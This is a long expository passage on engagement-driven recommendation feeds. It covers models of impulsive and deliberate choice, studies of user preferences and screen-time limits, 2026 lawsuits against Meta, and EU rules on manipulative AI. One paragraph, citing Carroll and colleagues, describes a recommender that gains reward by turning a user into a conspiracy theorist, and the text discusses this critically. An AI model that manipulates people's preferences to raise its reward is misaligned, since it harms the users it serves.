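Audits and logs record what platforms offered and what people watched, but people sometimes watch a video and wish they hadn't. Economists infer revealed preferences from what people choose, and stated preferences from what people say they want. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences, treating continued watching as a sign that the user wants more. That inference can be wrong because people also pause on videos they dislike, as in Brown's example of the twelve-second video.

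### Two selves and one click record

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a company could make its users worse off while sincerely trying to please them. In its example, a guest at a party eats a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest would rather the host took it away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

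Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The model treats the deliberate self's wishes as what the user really wants, and it uses four quantities:

- v is the average value of a video to the deliberate self while it is still interested;
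- W is the value of spending the same time away from the platform;
- q is the chance, after each video, that the deliberate self wants another;
- p is the chance that a video draws the impulsive self on to the next one.

Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos the deliberate self wants, and the second covers the extra ones the user watches after the deliberate self has had enough. As an invented example, suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The deliberate self then wants five videos on average, gains 1 from each of them, and loses 1 from each extra one.

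| p | Videos wanted | Extra videos | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 5.7 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 (a visit would bring −0.7) |

On a different app, a user might watch nine videos because their deliberate self stays interested in all of them. That session is as long as the one in the third row, but its net benefit is 9 instead of 1. A company that records only session length cannot tell the two sessions apart.

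If the company makes its videos steadily more tempting, sessions get longer until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation (p) changes, sessions are longest at exactly the point where the user gains nothing from them. But more tempting videos are often better too. If their value to the user (v) rises along with p, users can get happier as sessions get longer, up to a point. A company would therefore need to know what kind of content it has before deciding how far to rely on engagement as a sign that users are happy.

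The deliberate self in this model correctly predicts how long it will get stuck, so it stays away when a visit would do more harm than good. Real people may predict this less accurately. A user who thinks p is 0.8 when it is really 0.85 expects a small gain, so they keep opening the app and lose a little each time.

Users could also try to teach the system what they want by refusing tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this takes. In one example, someone wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. The deliberate self decides whether to start listening, and the impulsive self decides how long to go on. Skipping the singer helps teach the system what the listener wants, but the listener gives up a song they would have enjoyed.

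Shirali measures foresight as a horizon, roughly the number of recommendations ahead that the listener takes into account. If many other people want the singer, so that the system plays the singer by default, skipping is worthwhile only for listeners whose horizon is longer than

value of calm music ÷ (value of calm music − value of the singer).

If calm music is worth 10 to the listener and the singer is worth 8, the listener's horizon must be longer than 10 ÷ 2 = 5 recommendations for resisting the system to be worthwhile. Less patient listeners go along with the system, and it keeps playing the singer. The threshold is highest when the two are almost equally good, which is also when the listener loses least by going along.

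A button for showing disinterest, such as X's "not interested" button, makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If the nuisance counts as a loss of 1 for the listener, and the listener usually stays with the singer twice as long as with calm music, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5. But the model assumes that users know what is good for them and that the system interprets their refusals perfectly, so it probably understates the effort that real users need.

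### What Twitter users said they wanted

The mismatch in these models is an assumption, but researchers have looked for it on a real platform. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with users' answers about individual tweets. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's algorithmic feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the tweets and asked the person whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

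Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithmic feed kept people on the platform longer, so on politics, engagement favored the algorithmic feed while stated preferences favored the chronological one.

Milli and colleagues found that readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the algorithm's tweets than with the chronological ones. Anger increased most, and it increased even more among political tweets. The researchers had expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that people return to a service that makes them feel good.

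The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want could therefore make a feed more one-sided. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might also find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

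Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports a related finding from X. Ziv Epstein and co-authors surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values and scored the posts in those users' two feeds for the same values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people responding more to posts they disagree with. This is less direct evidence than answers about particular tweets, because people may want to read things that conflict with their values. A committed traditionalist, for example, may have good reasons to follow the case against tradition.

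Users can also build a feed around such values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, in which people set weights on the values they wanted to see and software ranked posts by those weights. The resulting feeds matched their personal values and differed substantially from the platform's engagement-driven feeds.

### Limits people set for themselves

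People give up nothing by answering a survey, so they may describe the users they would like to be. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) examined what people would do about their own use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their screen time.

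They defined addiction as a combination of habit and poor self-control. Habit means that using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. Poor self-control means using it more than one would have chosen in advance. The experiment tested each part with a separate randomised treatment.

To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. These people still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

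To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and most participants could not immediately override a limit they had reached. Setting limits was optional, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Use in the group offered the tool fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

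Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the 22-minute reduction they observed, because the estimate includes the effect of habit. Using less today weakens the habit, which reduces use tomorrow, and these reductions accumulate. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds, but most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a higher figure.

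The effect also varied widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13% in *Digital addiction*, a policy paper based on the same experiment. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The participants had volunteered and were not typical of American adults, although adjusting for this raised the estimate. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, which probably made the tool more effective than a similar one they would have to find in a settings menu.

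The experiment's main weakness as evidence about recommendation systems is that it did not change any ranking. Messages from friends and ordinary web browsing could account for some of the 48 minutes. The data also predate the boom in short-video feeds, which may be more tempting than anything the researchers studied.

### The price of leaving alone

A time limit helps only if the problem is a lack of self-control. Someone may instead keep using an app because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They asked how much money each student would need to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, then how much they would need if other students left too.

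The students had a reason to answer honestly, because they knew the researchers would later draw a price at random and make the offer only to people whose answers implied they would accept it. A student who asked for too much could miss a deal worth taking. The amounts below are averages from the team's policy paper, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

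| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student leaves, and the researchers ask the other participants to leave too | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants at the university leave (current users' answers) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants at the university leave (non-users' answers included) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

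The first and third rows are consistent because users want money to give up TikTok while others keep it, but would pay to have it gone from the whole campus. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when everyone uses it. A user who then quit alone would lose another $55, for a total loss of $79. For Instagram, the loss is $6 when everyone uses it and $53 for a user who quits alone. Economists usually count the $55 as a benefit of TikTok, but here it measures how much worse quitting alone is than staying, and both are worse than a campus without the app. Adding average answers to two questions gives only a rough guide, but it shows why a high price for leaving does not prove that users are glad the app exists.

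The second row helps separate two effects. The first is that TikTok is worth $16 less to a student when some of the others may leave, because there are fewer people to interact with. This is normal for any network, including the telephone. The second effect, which makes this a trap, is that each person who joins also makes life worse for people who stay out. Among participants who did not use TikTok, 83% would pay something for everyone to leave.

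Despite these averages, not every user feels trapped. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for a collective exit, compared with 46% of Instagram users. But when asked whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. Only 5% wanted a world without Maps, which the researchers included as an app with no social side. The two questions differ, since someone could welcome four weeks without TikTok on campus and still not want it to disappear from the world. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the two measures are highly correlated across individuals, but the reversal is a reason not to rely on either percentage alone.

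The researchers also asked users who wished an app did not exist why they kept using it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76% of the Instagram group and 40% of the TikTok group. About a third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, compared with about a tenth of the Instagram group, so poor self-control and fear of exclusion may matter to different degrees on different apps.

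Other research finds that people value social media highly. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) ran choice experiments with 19,923 American users, a much larger and more representative sample. On average, people valued a month of access at $101 for Facebook, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. But the researchers asked people about leaving a platform while others stayed. A trapped student would also name a high price for doing that, so the results are compatible with a trap.

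Personal friendships may explain only part of that price. In the study by Aral and colleagues, users' direct connections accounted for 8% to 24% of a platform's value, depending on the platform. Much of the rest may come from content, or from keeping up with what everybody is talking about.

*Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that leaving a platform alone differs from leaving together. It compared a proposed American ban on TikTok with a single user switching it off, and found that people valued other social apps substantially more under the ban. An alternative is worth more when one's friends are moving to it too. This is not a replication of the finding that users want a collective exit. That finding also comes from students, young adults whose fear of missing out may be stronger than older people's. Some of the researchers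 have since founded Nomo, a company that organises shared breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

### Is a collective trap coercive?

A student who would have to be paid $55 to leave TikTok is in much the same position as Lena on the feed that is hard to leave. Usually nobody has made a threat, so by most definitions this is not coercion. Leaving is hard because classmates stay, though most of them are not trying to keep anyone there.

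Pressure is a better description when friends criticise someone for being offline or when a company sends notifications designed to make users feel left out. The company contributes less when users worry about missing a party that nobody has mentioned to them.

A company can also deepen the trap without threatening or deceiving anyone. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that it can increase demand by making life without its product worse instead of improving the product. For example, people without an account can't see comments on TikTok or full threads on X. Such restrictions may have other purposes, but a company that adopts one mainly to make staying away harder shares responsibility for the trap and acts more like the employer who bans boats.

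Exploiting a weakness is different again, because it targets the user's self-control. In the model of two selves, a company would do this by choosing videos that raise p while knowing that its users would rather stop. According to Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, an account of research at UNSW Business School, platforms do not need to addict users, only to make leaving worse than staying. That may be true of some users, but the screen-time experiment suggests that many others have trouble stopping. The two problems can reinforce each other, because one person's overuse gives friends another reason to stay online.

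These problems call for different remedies. A strict time limit could help someone who scrolls until one in the morning, but it would cut off a student who stays on a platform only because others do from their conversation. That student needs the others to leave at the same time. An American campaign called "Wait Until 8th" applies this idea to phones. Parents pledge not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, and the pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same school year have signed.

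### What regret and habit do not prove

People often wish they had spent their time differently, and that regret alone is weak evidence that someone has wronged them. In the screen-time survey, participants also said they exercised too little, saved too little and ate too much unhealthy food. Habits can also be good for people. Someone who uses an app to learn a language may want to use it more as they improve. Allcott and colleagues accept that habit can reflect learning, and they count it as part of a problem only when it combines with poor self-control.

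The word "addiction" is disputed here. The American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no such diagnosis for social media. The economists' definition covers anyone who forms a habit and overuses an app, including people whom no doctor would treat. Paying people to use their phones less improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

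People can also overuse social media and still benefit greatly from it overall. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20 billion a year across American users. They compare this with estimates that single platforms bring their users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. The collective-trap experiment casts doubt on that comparison, because the larger figures may include what people would pay to avoid being left out. But neither experiment supports the general claim that users get nothing from social media.

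For design, the important distinction is between features that are merely engaging and features that users would remove if they could choose in advance. A better drama series makes people want to set aside more time for it, while autoplay might make them want a time limit. Both increase viewing, and Allcott and colleagues say more research is needed to distinguish the two kinds of feature.

Stated preferences also have weaknesses. People may tire of rating 20 tweets, or say they want serious news because it sounds respectable. Brown notes that some preferences form only when somebody asks about them, so a survey of them partly creates what it measures. People also cannot ask for things they do not yet know they would like. Brown mentions Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines. A feed based only on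 her earlier stated preferences might never have shown her those series.

The self-control experiment is less open to these objections because it did not rely only on what people said. Participants chose limits that locked them out of their apps, and gave up money to keep the tool that set those limits. Limiting Tuesday's screen time on Monday is behaviour, just as scrolling on Tuesday is, and a platform that learns only from scrolling misses this evidence of what people want.

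Showing that someone used an app against their own better judgement is not enough to show that the app manipulated them, since a bored person can do the same with a television or a bag of crisps. To attribute an hour of unwanted scrolling to a company, one would need to show that its ranking or design caused the scrolling. Most accounts of manipulation would also require some evidence of intent or recklessness.

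## Court records and regulators' findings

Outsiders rarely learn what a company knew about its own feed, but a court can order it to hand over internal documents and make its executives testify under oath. Courts did so in several American cases in 2026, most of them about harm to teenagers. A verdict settles whether a company is liable under a particular law. Proving liability may take less evidence than a scientist would want, and may not require showing that anyone was manipulated.

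### Two verdicts in two days

On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. The act prohibits deceptive or unfair business practices, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*. Much of the case concerned what Meta had told the public about safety. Jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms but would have stayed away if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. They settled on 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

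The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for Instagram and YouTube, and found that they had failed to warn users about the risks, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Scientific American (2026) put the award at $6 million. The case concerned one young woman's health, so the jury did not have to decide how the apps affect most users. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies have appealed.

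### What Meta's employees wrote

The New Mexico case continued without a jury. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. His judgment, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), quotes several internal documents.

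In a May 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals", which drew on nearly 80 of Meta's own studies, employees wrote that approval and acceptance are "huge rewards for teens" and that notifications, comments and likes keep teenagers coming back to Instagram. One graphic linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. The employees also wrote that the part of the brain responsible for judgement and foresight is still immature in teenagers, and that their attraction to novelty and reward makes them "very vulnerable".

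A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that about 7.4% used the app when most people would be asleep. In June 2023, Meta's researchers wrote that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Engagement terms are the parts of the scoring formula that predict what users will do.

Some of the most damaging documents concerned recommendations of people. In June 2019, Meta's staff found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for sexual exploitation, belonged to teenagers. In a chat the following year, an employee blamed the "People You May Know" feature for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. This could have happened without anyone at Meta intending it, because a system that predicts whom a user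 will engage with will recommend children to an adult who engages with children, unless someone prevents it.

Biedscheid concluded that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. That is close to the recklessness that Marcia Baron considers enough for manipulation. But both sides in a lawsuit choose the documents that help them, and a company may study its product's risks without planning to exploit them. Still, Meta kept many of the features after its own staff had described the risks, and that counts against it.

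The documents quoted in the judgment are about time, habit and contact with strangers. They do not show Meta trying to change teenagers' opinions or, as Stuart Russell feared, to make their tastes easier to predict. Arvind Narayanan, who testified as an expert on social media algorithms, said that Meta commonly relied on very short-term experiments. If so, it had less opportunity to select ranking algorithms whose benefits appear only after people's tastes have changed.

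### The dispute over harm and addiction

To estimate how much harm social media had caused, Biedscheid relied partly on Zachary Ward, a health science expert who had analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students. Ward estimated that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. That is about 1 in 10 of all children that age.

Ward used data from a survey, not a randomised experiment, so he adjusted for the other factors the survey recorded. This adjustment may not correct for the possibility that some teenagers use their phones more because they are already unhappy. Ward also drew on medical research with stronger designs. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that a causal link is supported by most studies that follow teenagers over time and by experiments in which people cut back.

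Three of Meta's experts replied that the research does not definitively show that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and remarked that none of them regularly treats patients. That is a weak reason to discount them, because clinicians mostly see young people who are already ill. But a judge has to decide with the studies that exist. Under New Mexico law, a cause also need not be the only one, as long as it is a significant link to the harm.

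Even if Ward is right, his figures cover social media as a whole, including rival apps and messages from friends, so they do not isolate the recommendation system.

Critics also object to the word "addiction". Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. Nesi thinks the word may suit the few people who cannot stop using social media despite serious damage to their lives, but not the vast majority of users. She adds that reserving the word for them strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable.

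Part of this disagreement is about what counts as addiction. The 18.3% in Meta's presentation is not a tiny minority, but it measures problematic use, which is a broader category than addiction. A much smaller group, the top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users, spent at least 290 minutes a day on it. Nesi's view is compatible with the Los Angeles verdict, which concerned one person. It is harder to reconcile with the New Mexico judgment, whose findings cover a whole state, although Biedscheid wrote that his findings did not depend on the label "addiction".

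Masnick's other objection is legal. Section 230, an American law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. He argues that lawyers have got around it by describing editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects, and that they could use the same theory against any website. Biedscheid answered that the state had sued over Meta's own designs and features.

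That answer is more convincing for some features than for others. A notification at 2 a.m. can wake a teenager whatever it is about. But infinite scroll wouldn't hold anyone's attention if the posts were dull, and a ranking system only chooses among posts. Masnick's objection is therefore strongest when applied to the ranking system, which is the part of the platform that matters most to whether users are being manipulated.

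### What the New Mexico order left alone

Biedscheid made a similar distinction when he chose remedies. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must stop most push notifications at night and during school hours, hide "like" counts by default, and limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. It also may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who has no connection with that minor.

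The judge refused to restrict Meta's use of autoplay, infinite scroll or content recommendations, even though he found that they contribute to addictive or problematic use. He reasoned that restricting them could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because these features determine how people see other users' posts. He also reasoned that a ban on Meta alone could unfairly damage its business, since its rivals use the same features. He called the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational" and granted none of them.

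The judgment therefore treats ranking as Meta's own conduct when assigning liability, but as too closely tied to users' speech when deciding the remedy. Biedscheid tried to compensate by requiring that new teenage users see an informational screen every day for their first 30 days, on topics such as "rabbit holing" and how to reset the algorithm. Like any explanation of ranking, these screens do little for someone who knows what the feed is doing and still cannot stop using it.

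Huamani and Schuettler (2026) collected reactions to the order for the Associated Press in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was disappointed that the order left out the features she considers most important in problematic use. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics said the evidence against any single feature will be weaker, because the features cause harm in combination. If she is right, courts that examine features one at a time will tend to underestimate the benefit of removing several together. Meta has said it will appeal.

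### The states' case ends without a verdict

Another trial opened in Oakland, California, in mid-August, for the first four of the 29 states that had sued Meta in 2023. According to Fortune (2026), the states alleged that Meta had built features such as infinite scroll, notifications and appearance-altering filters to exploit adolescents' vulnerabilities, and had concealed its research findings. Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*.

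An allegation that a company exploits weaknesses and hides doing so is close to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's proposed definition of manipulation. The jury never ruled on the allegation because the two sides settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

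Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major platforms adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The guaranteed part averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, as reported in Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

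Meta also agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can raise, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. That is 60 hours over a 30-day month, compared with New Mexico's 90. Meta pays the full amount only if its rivals accept similar limits, which addresses Biedscheid's concern.

A settlement is poor evidence of what a company did because, as Calvert (2026) notes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, both sides give something up to avoid the risk of losing. Courts may still hear more evidence, because Meta's settlement with the states does not end the lawsuits by injured individuals and school districts, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

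### Is a feed a mirror or a message?

Lawmakers can regulate ranking directly, as long as free-speech law allows it. California's SB 976 prohibits platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", which are personalised from a user's past behaviour, unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block key parts of the law, arguing that choosing what goes into a feed is speech. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the reasoning.

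The companies relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Moody v. NetChoice*, which protects a platform's choices about moderation. Davila agreed that moderation can express a view, as when a company removes posts promoting self-harm because it judges them morally wrong. But a platform recommends cat videos because software predicts that the user will watch them, not to express a view about cats. Davila called such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In this preliminary ruling, Davila decided only that the companies are unlikely to win their challenge.

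It is misleading to describe a feed as a mirror of what users want. New weights alone reordered the two bus posts for a user whose interests had not changed, and Milli's team found that Twitter's algorithm picked political tweets that users wanted less than those in a chronological feed. There would also be less reason to protect children from a feed if it only reflected what they already wanted.

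Davila's legal argument can hold without the metaphor. He argues that the company is not expressing an opinion, and a machine can affect people without expressing anything, as a noisy factory does when it keeps its neighbours awake. His argument is harder to defend when a company adjusts its ranking to promote or discourage certain views, because that looks much more like editing.

Other courts have classified feeds differently. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which Biedscheid cited, an algorithm had promoted a video of a "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old, who died attempting it. A federal appeals court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not protect the company. Platforms want protection under both the First Amendment and Section 230, but the arguments for the two conflict. If a recommendation is the company's own speech, the First Amendment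 may protect it and Section 230 may not. If it isn't, the company loses its free-speech argument but has a better claim that it only passes on other people's posts.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

European law prohibits some manipulation by name. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025, and bans the sale or use of an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
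- Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- It thereby causes them to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken".
- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The last condition excludes much of what people dislike about feeds. A feed may lead someone to scroll for an hour when they otherwise would not have, but that is rarely a significant harm by itself, though months of lost sleep might be. The ban also concerns behaviour, so a change in preferences matters only if it leads to a harmful decision. While the law was in draft, Matija Franklin and two co-authors urged the EU to cover changes in preferences as well, but the final text does not mention such changes.

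The word "purposefully" can be read in two ways. The narrow reading, which takes the word in its everyday sense, requires that somebody meant the system to manipulate people, so the ban would not cover an engagement ranker that arrived at a manipulative tactic by trial and error. The broad reading requires only that the technique work by undermining people's choices. It fits better with the phrase about objective or effect, and with a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law) stating that nobody need have intended significant harm.

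The European Commission favours the broad reading in its 2025 guidelines, recognising that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. This resembles Klenk's proposal to replace intention with function. But the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, and they treat personalised recommendations as persuasion when the system is transparent and users can control it. That would cover the bread suggestion that Lena could switch off. Unexplained engagement ranking is harder to classify, and a regulator would still have to prove that it impaired people's decisions and caused serious harm.

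### Addictive design under EU law

The EU has pursued addictive design mainly through another law, the Digital Services Act. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' wellbeing. The Commission can penalise a platform for handling a risk badly without proving that it manipulated anyone.

The first case to end concerned TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. TikTok committed to withdrawing the rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment legally binding in August 2024. The withdrawal removed an incentive to keep watching but did not change how videos were ranked.

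In February 2026 the Commission went further and issued preliminary findings against TikTok's main app. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommendation system, arguing that constant new content puts users on "autopilot". It also found that TikTok had paid too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. The Commission suggested that TikTok would have to introduce effective screen-time breaks and change the recommendation system itself, a step Biedscheid refused to take. TikTok rejected the findings. A company can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission opened a similar investigation into Facebook and Instagram in May 2024.

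A planned Digital Fairness Act would deal with addictive design and manipulative interfaces through consumer law, which also covers companies too small for the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text before it becomes law.

### Defect, manipulation or coercion?

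| Case or law | What the claim turns on | Closest idea |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | Careless design and failure to warn | Product defect |
| New Mexico jury verdict | Misleading or unfair conduct, including what Meta said about safety | Manipulation by deception |
| New Mexico nuisance ruling | Harm to the community from how Meta runs its platforms | Product defect, treated like pollution |
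| States' settled lawsuit | Exploiting adolescents' weaknesses and hiding the risks | Manipulation |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Techniques that impair decisions and cause significant harm | Manipulation |
| Digital Services Act cases | Failure to assess and reduce risks | Product safety |

The deception in the New Mexico case was mainly about the platforms, not the posts on them. Meta's statements could have misled a parent about Instagram's safety even if every post in a child's feed was true. A product-defect claim is easier to apply to a ranking algorithm because nobody has to show that the software or its designers intended to mislead anyone. For the same reason, the Los Angeles verdict is not a finding that Instagram or YouTube manipulated its users.

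None of these claims depends on the company having coerced anyone. EU consumer law could cover coercion by a platform, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits "aggressive" practices, which include coercion and using a position of power to pressure a consumer. This rule would apply more clearly to the app that threatened to delete Lena's photographs than to an ordinary feed.

The clearest coercion in the New Mexico record came from other users. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish nude images of a child unless the child pays. Investigators in the state receive dozens of reports of sextortion on Instagram each month. But Biedscheid found that the most significant harm came from the algorithm's recommendations, which had introduced adults and adolescents to each other.

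## When shaping preferences is acceptable

Court cases about feeds mostly concern harm or deception. Whether it is acceptable for a company to change what people want without deceiving them is a separate question. We can't require a feed to have no influence, because it has to put something first, and people often come to like what they see a lot of. Teachers, friends and librarians shape taste too. Brown argues that we become who we are partly through other people's recommendations, which affect even our choice of career or partner.

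Marta and Owen are invented users of two recommendation systems. Marta listens to pop. Her music app plays her a little jazz, then more, and after a year she prefers it to pop. Owen watches videos about model railways. His feed starts to include videos about restoring old slot machines, then videos of people winning on them. After a year he would rather watch gambling than trains, and he places bets most evenings. Both systems were maximising the time people spent on them, and nobody planned either change. Most people would object only to what happened to Owen, but it is hard to turn that objection into a rule that a company could apply in advance.

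In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who would at first rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100 but would rate it at +100 once he had become a conspiracy theorist. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them would soon gain by converting him, like the app that moved its user from gardening videos to quarrels. But the researchers point out that the same numbers can also describe a change that seems desirable, such as coming to like jazz. The ratings before and after therefore can't distinguish Marta's case from Owen's.

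### Why satisfied users are not enough

The usual defence of recommendation systems is that they give people what they want. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, call this a welfare argument, since it assumes that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off. They consider it "severely undertheorized and defective" because research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate. In their view, the field relies on old economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have discredited.

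The argument moves from what Owen clicks on to what he wants, and then from what he wants to what is good for him. The screen-time experiment, in which people paid to limit their own future use, is a reason to doubt the first step. The second step fails if he wants to gamble because he misunderstands the odds. The argument is even weaker if the system helps to produce his wants, because if his satisfaction proved that the feed had served him well, any feed could meet that standard by changing him enough.

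The philosopher Jon Elster raised this problem long before social media. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a book first published in 1983, he discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare means getting what you want, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust in this way to what is available. The opening pages of the reissued book, also titled *Sour Grapes*, add that if people's preferences adapted without limit, they would be satisfied whatever we did, so the aim of satisfying them would not tell us what to do.

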